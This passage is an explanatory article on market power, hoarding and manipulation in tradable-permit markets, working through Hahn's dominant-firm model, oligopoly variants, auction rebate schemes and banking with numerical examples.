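# Market power, hoarding and price manipulation in permit markets

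## What is a permit market, and what counts as abusing one?

A permit market rations a shared resource. A regulator decides how much of the resource people may use over some period, issues that many permits, and lets the holders trade them. Each permit is a right to emit or use one unit, and the total number of permits for the period is the cap. The resource is often the air's capacity to absorb pollution, but it can also be a fish stock or a river. A 1999 OECD survey, cited in Tietenberg's *The Tradable-Permits Approach to Protecting the Commons* (2003), counted 75 such schemes in fisheries, nine in air pollution, five each in water pollution and land use, and three in water supply.

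Without a cap, a factory pays nothing for the air it pollutes. A cap turns the air into a capped commons, where a polluter needs a permit for each unit it uses and nobody else can then use that permit. Hahn and Stavins (2010), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, trace the idea to two economists of the 1960s, Thomas Crocker and John Dales. Each proposed that the regulator set the total, hand out rights that add up to it, and let polluters settle among themselves who cleans up.

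The fixed total also makes abuse possible. Farmers can plant more wheat when its price doubles, but only the regulator can create more permits, so a trader who acquires enough of them need not fear new suppliers. Users who don't have enough permits must then buy from that trader, cut back, or break the law.

### The life of a permit

The European Union's emissions trading system (EU ETS) has the usual features of a permit market. Its permits are called "allowances", and the European Commission defines each one as the right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas. The cap falls every year. ICAP, a forum of governments with carbon markets, puts the yearly cut at 4.3% of a fixed baseline from 2024 to 2027 and 4.4% from 2028.

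Allowances reach users by auction or for free. EU law reserves 57% for auction (López Hernández, 2026, *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*), and the auctions raised more than €258 billion between 2013 and 2025. Most free allowances go to industries that might otherwise move their production, and their emissions, abroad. The regulator sets each plant's free allocation using a benchmark, the average emissions per unit of product among the cleanest 10% of plants. A plant that emits more than its benchmark has to buy allowances to cover the difference. Free allocation is generous largely for political reasons. Tietenberg found that schemes had so far needed to give existing users free permits to win their support, since existing users, unlike future ones, can block a scheme.

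The cycle ends with surrender, when users hand permits back to the regulator to cover their emissions. EU operators must submit a verified emissions report by 31 March and surrender the matching allowances by 30 September, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. An operator that falls short is publicly named and pays €100 for each missing tonne, a figure that rises with inflation. Under the rules in the Irish EPA's *Stationary Operators*, it must still surrender the missing allowances after paying the fine. The fine therefore does not cap the permit price, because a firm that is short must eventually obtain permits, whatever they cost.

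Under the American sulphur dioxide programme, a utility that emitted more than its allowances covered paid a fine and lost enough future allowances to make up the excess. Tietenberg attributes the programme's 100% compliance to these penalties and to the continuous emissions monitors that every covered utility had to install. He also warns against penalties so harsh that officials are reluctant to impose them.

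Some markets let owners bank permits they don't need this year, that is, keep them for a later compliance period. Under Article 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), owners can bank allowances issued since 2013 because these stay valid indefinitely. Permits also have a vintage, the year for which the regulator issued them. EU allowances issued since 2021 are marked instead with the ten-year period they belong to, and nobody can use them before that period starts. Southern California's RECLAIM programme, a market in nitrogen oxide permits that opened in 1994, had much stricter rules. Each credit covered one pound of emissions and expired at the end of its vintage year.

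Firms normally save, or bank, permits when they expect the cap to tighten, so a large stock of unused permits is no evidence of abuse. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, compares the banked stock to a mine. Firms build it up while permits are plentiful and run it down as they grow scarce. In a competitive market, the permit price meanwhile rises at the rate of interest, because everyone would want to buy and hold permits if it rose faster, and would sell them and invest the money elsewhere if it rose more slowly.

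### What perfect competition would deliver

To say that someone has distorted a price, one needs an idea of what the price would otherwise have been. The usual benchmark comes from *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (Montgomery, 1972). It is based on the marginal abatement cost, the cost to a polluter of avoiding one more unit of emissions. This cost normally rises as a firm reduces its emissions, because the firm makes the cheapest cuts first.

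In a perfectly competitive permit market, every trader is too small to move the price and takes it as given. Each polluter then abates until its marginal abatement cost equals the permit price, and the final pattern of emissions does not depend on who first received the permits. Hahn and Stavins call this the independence property.

A little algebra shows why. Take a firm that would emit *u* units if left alone and that received *a* permits for free. It abates *q* units at a cost of *C(q)* and needs permits for the remaining *u − q*. At a permit price *p* its whole bill is

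*C(q) + p(u − q − a)*

The bill is lowest where the marginal abatement cost equals the price, *C′(q) = p*. The free allocation *a* does not appear in this condition, so it makes the firm richer by *p* times *a* without changing how much abatement is worthwhile. Since every firm faces the same price, marginal costs end up equal across firms, which is also the condition for the lowest total cost. If one firm's last unit of abatement cost 8 and another firm could do one more for 3, shifting the unit to the second firm would save 5.

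Now put in numbers. Polluters A and B would each emit 10 units, and the cap is 10, so together they must abate 10. Each has a marginal abatement cost equal to the units it has abated: the fifth unit costs about 5, the sixth about 6. Abating *q* units then costs *q²*/2 in all. Equal marginal costs mean that each abates 5, the permit price is 5, and each spends 12.5 on abatement, which makes a total of 25. (With only two traders it is a stretch to say that neither can move the price. One can read A and B as two large groups of small firms.)

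The starting point affects only who pays:

| How the ten permits start out | Abatement by A and B | A's net bill | B's net bill | Auction revenue | Total abatement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five free to each | 5 and 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 25 |
| All ten free to A | 5 and 5 | −12.5 (a gain) | 37.5 | 0 | 25 |
| All sold at auction | 5 and 5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 50 | 25 |

If A received all ten permits and the regulator forbade trade, A would abate nothing and B would abate everything, at a cost of 50. Allowing trade would cut the cost to 25. A tax of 5 per unit would lead to the same emissions at the same cost as trade. But traders set the permit price, so one of them could manipulate it by cornering the market, which isn't possible with a tax set by the regulator.

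Montgomery's own proof was narrower than the textbook version. It dealt with pollutants whose harm depends on where they come down. *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits* (Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg, 1983) explains that independence held for his "pollution licenses", which gave rights to raise concentrations at particular points. For simple rights to emit, he needed a very restrictive condition on the first allocation. The paper traces this problem to his rule that no trade may worsen the air at any point, and shows that independence returns if trades need only respect the air-quality standard. The problem doesn't arise for carbon dioxide, which does the same harm wherever it is emitted.

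Hahn and Stavins list six things that can break independence in practice: transaction costs, market power, uncertainty, allocations that depend on a firm's later conduct, firms that do not minimise their costs, and regulators who treat firms differently. Fowlie and Perloff (2008), in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*, tested independence on RECLAIM. Firms with 10% more permits emitted 4–5% more, but the regulator had given more permits to firms it expected to have high abatement costs, which would have emitted more anyway. RECLAIM had also assigned firms at random to one of two compliance cycles, which created differences in allocation unrelated to costs. When Fowlie and Perloff used only those differences, they could no longer detect an effect. The random variation was limited, so this does not prove independence, but the confidence interval in their most robust estimates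 excluded the original 4–5%.

### Market power, hoarding, manipulation and speculation

A firm that buys 1,000 more permits than it needs this year may be cautious, betting that the price will rise, or preparing to squeeze other firms that need permits. The purchase looks the same in the registry in each case, and people tend to call all of it "hoarding" or "manipulation". Hoarding and manipulation are worth distinguishing because they harm different people and affect emissions differently.

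Market power is the ability to move the price profitably by buying or selling more or less. A firm can have it without using it. A large seller uses it by withholding permits from the market to raise their price, at buyers' expense. A large buyer holds back purchases to lower the price, at sellers' expense. If A in the example owned all ten permits and sold four instead of five, B would have to abate 6 units and the price would be 6. B's bill would rise from 37.5 to 42, and total abatement cost from 25 to 26. Emissions would still be 10, because A would use the extra permit itself. Emissions fall only if the large firm leaves permits unused. Hahn and Stavins cite a model by Arun Malik that allows for this. Consumers can also suffer if a firm drives up the permit price to raise costs for its competitors in the product market.

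Hoarding means holding more permits than a firm's present and expected needs can explain. The motive may be innocent, since a firm that fears a shortage can hoard with no thought of selling at a profit. Either way, hoarding hurts firms that are short of permits this year. Where permits last indefinitely, it delays emissions until the hoarder uses or sells its stock. Where they expire, as in RECLAIM, each unused permit means one unit is never emitted. In the EU, hoarding may also reduce later supply, because the Commission counts surplus allowances every year and, when the surplus is large, moves allowances from future auctions into a reserve. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* puts the 2025 surplus at 1.02 billion allowances. That total can't be used to distinguish hoarding from sensible precaution.

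Manipulation involves deceiving other traders or trapping them. A manipulator might report sales that never took place, or post bids it means to cancel, so that others misjudge demand and trade at a false price. Or it might attempt a corner, holding so many permits that firms facing a surrender deadline cannot meet their obligations without buying from it. Total emissions need not change in either case, but more of the abatement may fall to firms for which it is more expensive.

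An ordinary speculator buys hoping the price will rise, or sells hoping it will fall, and is too small to move the price and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The price may still swing. In September 2026 S&P Global quoted a commentator who said that institutions were betting on a rise in EU allowances, and that the market was so thin that it would not take much to set off a sell-off. Another thought that last-minute buying by operators before the 30 September deadline might push the price up. Neither was describing an offence. A speculator who guesses wrong bears the loss, while a polluter who has to buy during an upswing pays more and one who sells receives more. At most, these swings move some emissions from one year to another.

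None of this conduct can by itself push total emissions above the cap, because a permit held in an account covers no emissions. Emissions in a single year can exceed the permits issued that year if firms use banked permits, but cumulative emissions can't exceed the total issued over the years. This assumes that firms comply. If the price rises far enough, some will emit without permits and pay the penalty. In the EU they still owe the missing allowances, so a breach only delays compliance. If a system fined firms without requiring them to make up the missing permits, total emissions would exceed the cap.

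The more serious danger to the environment is that high prices lead the regulator to loosen the cap. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed slowing the yearly cut in the EU cap to 3.7% for 2031–2035 and 1.7% for 2036–2040. OPIS's *EU ETS Proposal Softens Carbon Cap Cuts* presents this as a response to pressure from industry, and cites the analyst Mark Lewis's view that installations could go on emitting for nearly a decade longer than under current rules. The governments that López Hernández cites, in a related dispute over free allowances, complained about energy prices and global competition, not withheld permits. But the same lobby could make the same argument about a price spike caused by hoarding, and the regulator might well act before anyone found the cause. If a trader withheld a million permits and this led the regulator to issue two million more, the trader would have raised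 the permitted total even without emitting anything.

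## How can one large firm move the permit price?

In the earlier example, polluter A owned all ten permits and pushed the price from 5 to 6 by selling four of them instead of five. Hahn's doctoral thesis, *An Assessment of the Viability of Marketable Permits* (1981), introduced the standard way to work out how many permits A would sell if it wanted to earn as much as possible. The thesis examined a possible market for sulphur pollution in Los Angeles and led to *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984), the article that most later research builds on.

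### One dominant firm and a fringe

Hahn's model has a dominant firm, which is large enough to move the price, and a fringe of small firms that take the price as given. All firms receive free permits that are valid only in the period for which the regulator issued them, so no firm can store them. In Montero's version, the dominant firm first announces how many permits it will sell or buy, and the fringe firms then trade until the market clears.

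The dominant firm can work out the second step before it takes the first. Suppose it sells *x* permits, where a negative *x* means a purchase. With the letters used earlier, and *m* for the dominant firm and *f* for the fringe, the fringe has to abate

*q_f = u_f − a_f − x*

Fringe firms buy permits as long as a permit costs less than abating another unit, so the price settles at their marginal abatement cost, *p = C_f′(q_f)*. Each additional permit the dominant firm sells lets the fringe abate one unit less. The fringe skips its most expensive unit, which lowers its marginal abatement cost and therefore the price.

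The dominant firm's own abatement is *q_m = u_m − a_m + x*, because it cannot use a permit that it has sold. It picks the *x* that maximises its sales revenue less its abatement cost,

*p(x)·x − C_m(q_m)*

and at the best *x*

*C_f′(q_f) − x·C_f″(q_f) = C_m′(q_m)*

The first term is the price. *C_f″* is the slope of the fringe's marginal cost curve, so the second term is the revenue the firm loses on its other sales when selling one more permit lowers the price. The left side is marginal revenue, the extra money from selling one more permit. The dominant firm abates until its marginal abatement cost equals marginal revenue, whereas a small firm abates until that cost equals the price.

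For a seller, marginal revenue is lower than the price, so it stops selling and abating while its next unit of abatement would still cost less than the fringe's. (Montero writes that such a seller abates more than is efficient, but his equation implies that it abates less.) For a buyer, *x* is negative and the left side is higher than the price, since one more permit costs the firm the price plus a small increase on every other permit it buys. It therefore does some abatement that costs more than the price, because buying fewer permits keeps the price down.

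Suppose now that A is the dominant firm and B is a large group of small firms. As before, each would emit 10 units without a cap, the cap is 10, and the marginal abatement cost equals the number of units abated. If A owns all ten permits and sells *x* of them, B must abate 10 − *x* units, so the permit price is also 10 − *x*. A's marginal revenue is 10 − 2*x*. Its marginal abatement cost is *x*, since it has to abate one unit for each permit sold. These are equal when A sells 3.33 permits, at a price of 6.67.

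| Permits A sells | Price | A's revenue | A's abatement cost | A's net gain | Total abatement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (competitive) | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 8 | 16 | 26 |
| 3.33 (best for A) | 6.67 | 22.2 | 5.6 | 16.7 | 27.8 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 29 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 14 | 34 |

Withholding permits lowers A's revenue all the way down the table, though slowly at first, because the higher price makes up for most of the lost sales. A profits because it uses the withheld permits itself, which saves it some abatement. At its best point, A is 4.2 better off than under competition, while B's bill rises from 37.5 to 44.4. B's extra cost exceeds A's gain by about 2.8, which is wasted because B is doing abatement that A could have done more cheaply.

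The same reasoning applies to a buyer if A starts with no permits and B has all ten. Under competition, A would buy five permits at a price of 5. As a dominant buyer, it buys only 3.33, the price drops to 3.33, and A abates 6.67 units. A's combined cost of abatement and permits falls from 37.5 to 33.3, and B's gain from selling shrinks from 12.5 to 5.6. Total abatement cost is again 27.8. The two cases are symmetric because the marginal cost curves are straight lines. Emissions are ten in both cases.

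### Why a large polluter may have no power at all

If A starts with exactly five permits, the number it would use under competition, it gains nothing by moving the price. It neither sells nor buys permits, so it would not earn money from a higher price or save money from a lower one. In the equation, *x* is zero, so the second term disappears and marginal costs are equal across all firms, as in a competitive market.

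For any other free allocation *a* to A, with the remaining permits going to B, the price in the example is (10 + *a*)/3 and the total abatement cost is 25 + (*a* − 5)²/9. Each permit moved from B to A raises the price by 1/3. The cost above the minimum of 25 grows with the square of the gap between *a* and 5, so small gaps add little. If A gets six permits, the price is 5.33 and the excess cost is 0.11. If A gets eight, the price is 6 and the excess cost is 1.

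Hahn proved the general result that total abatement cost is lowest when the dominant firm's allocation equals the number of permits it uses, and rises as the allocation moves away from that point in either direction. If the fringe's demand for permits is linear, the excess cost also grows with the number of permits the dominant firm trades. So the independence property, which Montgomery's benchmark relies on, fails when one trader is large. The initial allocation then affects the total cost of cleanup as well as who pays for it.

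A firm's share of emissions is therefore a poor guide to its market power. A utility responsible for half of all emissions has no reason to move the price if its allocation matches its needs, while a smaller firm with a large surplus may have a strong one. Hahn explained this using net demand, the gap between the permits a firm holds and the number it wants to use.

In principle, the regulator could remove the problem by giving each large firm exactly as many permits as it would use in a competitive market. Montero thinks this is unlikely in practice. The regulator would need to know the firms' abatement costs, and even if it did, it would face political pressure over how it distributes permits. Costs also change, so a correct allocation would be wrong within a few years.

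Hahn estimated the effect of market power on sulphur oxide permits in Los Angeles, where one utility would have held between 23% and 48% of the permits in a competitive market, depending on the supply of natural gas and the air quality target. He assumed an extreme case in which the utility started with so few permits that it was the only buyer. With little gas available and the strictest target, the utility abated more to keep the permit price down, and its share of the permits fell from 31% to 20%. The loss of efficiency across his cases was only between zero and 10%. Marginal abatement costs were nearly flat over wide ranges, so moving abatement from one firm to another wasted little money. Hahn warned that the result was sensitive to small changes in the cost estimates, and he thought the risk serious enough to justify protections in the market's design.

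The model also implies that withholding is less attractive to a trader that emits nothing, because it can't use the permits it doesn't sell. Suppose that A and B are both made up of small firms, and an outsider owns all ten permits. Selling all ten brings in 50, while selling nine at 5.5 brings in 49.5, so the outsider sells them all. Under a looser cap of 12, selling all twelve at 4 brings in 48, but selling ten at 5 brings in 50, so the outsider would leave two unused and emissions would fall as well. For such a trader, withholding is profitable only if a cut in sales raises the price by a larger percentage than it reduces the quantity.

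### Several large traders

Most permit markets with one large firm have other large firms too. Suppose A were split into two independent halves, each with five permits and half of A's abatement options. Selling another permit would lower the price for both halves, but the seller would consider only the loss on its own sales. Together the halves would therefore sell 4 permits at a price of 6, compared with A's 3.33 permits, and total abatement cost would fall from 27.8 to 26. Ten equal pieces would together sell 4.76 permits at 5.24, close to the competitive outcome. If the pieces colluded, they would again sell 3.33.

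This is a Cournot model, in which each large trader chooses a quantity while taking the other large traders' quantities as given. Montero credits its first use in this field to Westskog, who in 1996 applied it to countries in an international carbon market, although Hahn's thesis had already worked through the case of two large firms. Each large trader *i* follows the same rule as before,

*C_f′(q_f) − x_i·C_f″(q_f) = C_i′(q_i)*

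and the outcome is efficient only if every one of them starts with its competitive emissions.

A country can be a large trader even when its permits are held by thousands of separate companies. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, allotted a fifth of the industrialised countries' permits to Russia and a third to the United States. Montero points out that a government could lower the world price by subsidising renewable energy at home, which reduces its companies' demand for permits, or raise it by taxing permit exports. An intention to move the price would be hard to prove, since governments also have domestic reasons for such policies.

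The Cournot version gives implausible predictions when the fringe is very small. Montero shows this with two large firms that have the same costs and would each emit one unit without abatement. One starts with a permit for its whole unit and the other with none, so the efficient trade is half a permit. When the fringe is about as large as one of these firms, the model predicts a trade of a quarter of a permit, which is plausible because each firm trades less to move the price in its favor. When the fringe is a thousandth of that size, the model predicts that the two large firms trade almost nothing, the firm without permits does nearly all the abatement, and the total cost is about twice what it would be if they bargained with each other.

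In the model, the permit price must equal the fringe's marginal abatement cost. When the fringe is tiny, even a small sale changes that cost a lot. A seller therefore fears that selling a few more permits will make the price fall sharply, and a buyer fears driving it up. Two real companies in this position would negotiate directly with each other.

The model in Malueg and Yates (2009), *Bilateral Oligopoly, Private Information, and Pollution Permit Markets*, has no fringe of price-taking firms. As Montero describes it, every firm gives a market maker a schedule of how many permits it would buy or sell at each price, and the market maker finds the price at which purchases equal sales. Buyers understate what permits are worth to them and sellers overstate it, so firms trade less than the efficient volume, though trade does not stop. With more firms, the schedules come closer to what permits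 are actually worth to each firm.

The price in this model equals the competitive price, whatever the number of firms and the starting allocation. Too few permits change hands, but an observer could not tell this from the price alone. Montero suspects that the price stays competitive partly because the firms have so little freedom. Each schedule must be a straight line with a fixed slope, and a firm can only shift it up or down. If firms could also choose the slope, he expects that there would be many possible outcomes, including the competitive one, and the theory would not determine which would occur.

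Dickson and MacKenzie (2016), in *Strategic trade in pollution permits*, also object that the market maker is a black box. In their model, sellers bring permits to a trading post and buyers bring money. The price *p* is the total money divided by the total permits, and each buyer receives permits in proportion to its share of the money. A buyer that adds money raises the price it pays, so if it already supplies a share *s* of the money, one more permit costs it *p*/(1 − *s*). A seller that supplies a share *s* of the permits gets only *p*(1 − *s*) for one more.

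These two formulas show why trade may fail. With two equal buyers and two equal sellers, each firm's share is a half, so an extra permit costs a buyer 2*p* and earns a seller *p*/2. Trade can start only if permits are worth at least four times as much to the buyers as to the sellers. If the buyers' marginal abatement cost is 9 and the sellers' is 3, nobody trades, even though trading the first permit would save 6. In general, Dickson and MacKenzie find that the price differs from the competitive one, and that a firm that would sell under competition may buy instead.

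The theory is fairly solid for one dominant firm and a real competitive fringe, but much weaker for a market of a few large traders. *Bilateral Oligopoly in Pollution Permit Markets* (Schnier, Doyle and colleagues, 2014) tested Malueg and Yates's approach in the laboratory. Subjects recognised the incentive to distort their schedules but did not follow it to the exact degree that the theory predicts. *Market power, private information, and the optimal scale of pollution permit markets* (Yates, Doyle and colleagues, 2013) applied its analysis to North Carolina's Neuse River and found that the market's performance was not very sensitive to its structure.

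### Auctions

When permits are auctioned instead of given away, every polluter is a buyer, and a large polluter has a reason to keep the price low. In a uniform-price auction, each bidder states how many permits it would buy at each price, and all winners pay the same clearing price. A large bidder can gain from bid shading, or bidding less than the permits are worth to it, because it pays less for each permit it wins, even though it wins fewer.

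Hahn analysed this as a supply problem. The large bidder subtracts everyone else's demand at each price from the permits on offer, which gives the supply curve it faces. Suppose in the example that the regulator auctions all ten permits and B's small firms bid honestly. If A buys *e* permits, B has to abate *e* units, so the price is *e*. A's best choice is 3.33 permits at a price of 3.33, the same as when it bought them from B.

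When A bought permits from B, the lower price hurt B. In the auction, B also buys at the lower price, and its bill drops from 37.5 to 27.8, a larger saving than A's. The regulator's revenue falls from 50 to 33.3, a loss the public bears. Other polluters therefore have little reason to complain about a large bidder that shades its bids.

Hahn qualified this result. The bidder has to know the other firms' demand over a wide range of prices and allow for trading after the auction. In the example, A's marginal abatement cost ends up at 6.67 and B's at 3.33, so both would gain from another trade. Hahn thought it premature to conclude, without a model of that second market, that large firms would abate too much. But bid shading isn't confined to auctions with one very large bidder. Montero notes that Robert Wilson's 1979 work on auctions of shares showed that prices can end up far below the competitive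 level even with many bidders.

A large firm may also skip the auction and buy permits afterwards. Suppose A expects that honest bidding by everyone would produce the competitive price of 5, at which its total cost would be 37.5. If A doesn't bid, B's firms take all ten permits, and A then buys from them as the dominant buyer of the earlier example. Its total cost falls to 33.3. If B's firms bid only for their own use, they get the permits for nothing, because ten permits cover all their emissions. If they foresee the resale, they will probably bid more, but that changes only the regulator's revenue. Montero doesn't claim that this strategy works in general, for instance when two large firms both consider it.

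His remedy keeps the uniform price but returns part of the payment to each bidder as a rebate. It relies on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves principle, under which each bidder pays exactly the cost that its purchase imposes on the others. The regulator works in four steps:

1. Every firm submits a demand schedule, and the regulator finds the clearing price.
2. For each firm, the regulator adds up the other firms' schedules and subtracts them from the permits on offer, which gives that firm's residual supply curve.
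3. The area under this curve, up to the number of permits the firm has won, is its final payment.
4. The firm gets back the difference between what it paid at the clearing price and this final payment.

In the example, honest bids give A five permits at a price of 5, so A initially pays 25. Because A holds those permits, B must abate five units, which costs B 12.5. A's final payment equals that cost, so A gets a rebate of 12.5. A also spends 12.5 on its own abatement, for a total of 25. If A understated its demand and won only 3.33 permits, it would pay 5.6 for them and 22.2 for abatement, or 27.8 in all. If it overstated its demand and won six, it would pay 18 for permits and 8 for abatement, or 26. Honest bidding costs A the least because A's total cost now equals the combined abatement cost of both polluters, which is lowest when A bids honestly.

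A's own bid has no effect on its residual supply curve, so honest bidding is best for A whatever the others do. Neither A nor the regulator needs to know anyone else's costs. The scheme makes little difference to small firms, because their purchases barely affect anyone and their rebates are close to zero. Montero also shows that even if some or all of the firms form a cartel, the permits still go where they are most useful, because the cartel bids as a single firm and shares out its permits internally. However, the regulator may earn very little from such a cartel.

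He simulated the auction for three pulp and paper mills and two wastewater plants whose waste uses up oxygen in an 18-kilometre stretch of the Bío-Bío River in Chile. Holding all five to a uniform limit would cost them $11.7 million a year. The auction met the same oxygen target with $3.8 million of abatement and $2.5 million in final payments for permits. The rebates ranged from $38 for the smallest plant to almost $578,000 for one of the mills. Even so, that mill and both wastewater plants would spend more on abatement and permits combined than on meeting the uniform limit.

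The scheme's main weakness is political, because firms used to free permits would have to pay for them, and the regulator can't hand back all the money without spoiling the incentive to bid honestly. Montero partly addresses this with a second refund, which depends only on what the other firms would have paid if the recipient had not existed. On the Bío-Bío, it reduced total permit payments to about a tenth of abatement costs, and only the mill with the largest rebate still fared worse than under the uniform limit. The refunds return all the money only when there are very many firms, which is when a dominant bidder is least of a problem.

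### Raising a rival's costs

So far we have considered only the large firm's spending on permits and abatement. But the firm also sells a product, such as electricity or cement, and its competitors may need the same permits. Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, were the first to point out that such a firm can raise its rivals' costs by selling fewer permits or buying more. The rivals then produce less, the price of the product rises, and the firm earns more on each unit it sells.

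The wish to hurt rivals can lead a firm to buy more permits than a dominant buyer otherwise would. The effect on market efficiency depends on whether the firm sells or buys permits. A dominant seller already sells too few, and this motive makes it sell even fewer. A dominant buyer without this motive buys too few, so the extra purchases bring it nearer to the efficient quantity unless it overshoots.

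The strategy works only if the firm's rivals compete with it for the same customers and depend on the same permits. A power company might gain by raising a rival generator's permit costs if both sell to the same grid and the rival can't easily cut its emissions. A steel mill gains nothing in the steel market by raising a power station's permit costs.

Montero doubts that anyone could detect the motive from trading records. He extended Hahn's model so that the dominant firm also moves first in the product market, and found two effects that encourage it to sell more permits. First, fringe firms can respond to scarce permits by producing less as well as by abating more, so the permit price falls less when the dominant firm sells more. Second, the dominant firm cuts its own output to raise the product price, so it pollutes less and has more permits to spare.

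In his numerical case these forces exactly cancel the wish to hurt rivals. The dominant firm and the fringe have identical costs, each unit of output causes one unit of emissions, and there are two permits in all. He compared a competitive product market with one in which the dominant firm uses its power, while leaving it free in both cases to use its power over permits:

| Free permits (dominant firm, fringe) | Permits the dominant firm trades, both cases | Permit price: competitive product market | Permit price: power in product market | Product price: competitive product market | Product price: power in product market |
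|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | none | 2.00 | 2.11 | 6.00 | 6.23 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | sells 0.33 | 2.17 | 2.29 | 6.00 | 6.24 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | buys 0.33 | 1.83 | 1.94 | 6.00 | 6.22 |

Both prices rise in every row, but the number of permits traded stays the same, so an investigator looking for unusual purchases would find none. With an even allocation, the dominant firm cuts its output from 2 units to 1.71. The fringe raises its output from 2 to 2.06 and has to abate more to stay within its permits, which pushes up the permit price.

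Montero accepts that the exact cancellation results partly from the numbers he chose, but his case shows that the trading pattern can't be predicted without knowing the details of both markets. In the American sulphur dioxide programme, some large polluters sold electricity in concentrated markets and were also net buyers of permits. That looks like the strategy Misiolek and Elder described, but Montero does not think the theory justifies treating it as evidence of market power in both markets.

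Dickson and MacKenzie also find that whether the permit price rises or falls depends on the product market. If each polluter has a monopoly over its own product, it produces less than a competitive firm would and needs fewer permits, so the permit price falls. If a few polluters sell the same product, they can demand more permits to raise one another's costs, which pushes the permit price up.

A better test would compare the permit price with each large firm's marginal abatement cost. In the example, A's marginal cost was 3.33 and the price was 6.67 when A was the dominant seller. When A was the dominant buyer, its marginal cost was 6.67 and the price was 3.33. Hahn's model predicts such a gap, although transaction costs or a firm's own mistakes could also cause one. The data are hard to get because firms rarely publish their abatement costs. The test would also miss some kinds of abuse.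 Kolstad and Wolak suspected that power companies in RECLAIM wanted expensive permits to justify higher electricity bids, and a company can do that without being large in the permit market.

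## When does storing permits become hoarding, and can a market be cornered?

Hahn's model assumes that permits expire at the end of each period. Most real markets let firms store them, so a large holder must decide when to sell as well as how many. People who accuse a firm of hoarding usually mean that it is storing permits. To judge the accusation, we first need to know how many permits firms would store if none could move the price.

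### How much would a competitive market store?

Firms bank permits when they expect the cap to tighten, and competition among them keeps the permit price rising at the interest rate. The same reasoning can be used to work out how long the banked permits should last.

Liski and Montero (2009) describe this path with three conditions in *Market power in an exhaustible resource market*. In a simple version, the regulator issues a stock of *s₀* spare permits at the start and then *a* permits every year. Polluters would emit *u* units a year without a cap, and they abate *q* of them. The interest rate is *r*, and the stock runs out at time *T*.

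1. Until *T*, the price grows at the rate of interest: *dp/dt = rp*.
2. At *T*, abatement reaches *u − a*, the level that polluters must keep up once they have only each year's new permits.
3. The stock exactly covers the emissions above the yearly issue until then: *s₀* equals the sum of *u − a − q* from the start to *T*.

Their worked example has two polluters with identical costs, a large firm and a fringe of small firms. Each would emit 2 units a year without abatement and receives 1 permit a year, and there are 5 spare permits at the start. Marginal abatement cost equals the number of units abated, and interest is 10% a year, compounded continuously. Once the stock has gone, each polluter must abate 1 unit a year, so the price is 1. Working backwards from that price gives a starting price of 0.449 if the stock is to last exactly eight years. If the price started lower, polluters would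 use up the stock too soon and the price would then jump. Anyone who saw the jump coming would buy beforehand and push up the early price.

In this example the firms begin with a bank of permits two and a half times the yearly issue, and they take eight years to use it up. Nobody is hoarding, because each polluter eventually uses 2.5 of the spare permits for its own emissions. As long as neither polluter can influence the price, it is the same whichever of them stores the permits in the meantime.

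### A large seller saves too much

If the large firm instead receives all 5 permits, it will sell some to the fringe, because it needs only 2.5 itself. It has the usual reason to sell slowly, but unlike in Hahn's model, it can save the permits it holds back and use or sell them later.

A competitive holder sells permits whenever their price grows more slowly than the rate of interest. A dominant seller spreads its sales over time so that its marginal revenue, not the price, grows at the rate of interest. If a fringe of small firms also owns part of the stock, the price must grow at the rate of interest for as long as those firms store permits. After they run out, the price grows more slowly, and only the large firm still stores permits.

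Montero and Liski and Montero report these results for the example:

| Who starts with the five spare permits | Starting price | Years until they run out | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half each (competitive outcome) | 0.449 | 8.0 | none |
| The fringe, so that the large firm is the only large buyer | 0.429 | 8.5 | 7% |
| The large firm, so that it is the only seller | 0.694 | 9.5 | 28% |

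The sole seller raises the starting price by 55%. Its own marginal abatement cost starts at only about 0.39, so it does too little of the early abatement and the fringe does too much. At first the price grows by less than 3% a year, well below the 10% interest rate, so an investor too small to affect the price would have no reason to hold permits.

Unlike in Hahn's model, withholding permits here changes the timing of emissions. At the start, the two polluters together abate about 1.08 units a year, compared with 0.90 under competition. They emit more later, when the seller releases the permits it saved, and total emissions over the years are the same.

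The model's equations reproduce the 28% loss only if one adds up discounted abatement costs until the permit stock runs out, which takes about 1.4 years longer with the sole seller than under competition. When both cases are compared over the same 9.4 years, abatement costs only about 3% more with the sole seller. The main harm in this example is therefore the much higher price that small firms pay for early permits, rather than the increase in the overall cost of abatement.

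### A large buyer cannot keep the price down

In Hahn's model, a dominant buyer with straight-line costs does as much damage as a dominant seller. With storage, the buyer has far less power. When the fringe owns the entire stock, the large firm lowers the starting price by less than 5%.

The large firm would like to make one small purchase of permits at the start and abate the rest itself. If it could commit to that plan, the price would fall further. But it would use up its permits before the small firms did, and another permit would then be worth more to it than the market price, so it would buy again. The small firms expect this and refuse to sell at a low price now. The economist Ronald Coase described the same problem for a monopolist that sells durable goods, whose customers delay buying because they expect it to cut its price later.

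The large firm can still gain a little by delaying its purchases. Each purchase it puts off makes the stock last slightly longer, which lowers the price today. But while the large firm waits, it has to do expensive abatement, and the small polluters keep using the stock for their own emissions.

Taking permits from a large firm and giving them to small ones therefore makes market power less likely. In Hahn's model, the same change could turn a powerful seller into an equally powerful buyer. Liski and Montero think their result strengthens the case for auctions, since an auction turns every large polluter into a buyer. But their model doesn't include the auction itself, so it doesn't address Montero's concern about bid shading.

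They also looked briefly at markets with two large firms. Two large buyers make the market more competitive, because each gains from the other's efforts to keep the price low and so does less itself. Two large sellers each hold back more today in the hope of a larger share of tomorrow's sales. If a large seller faces a large buyer, their efforts to move the price tend to cancel out in a one-period market, but when they can store permits, the seller releases its stock even more slowly.

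### Telling hoarding from prudent banking

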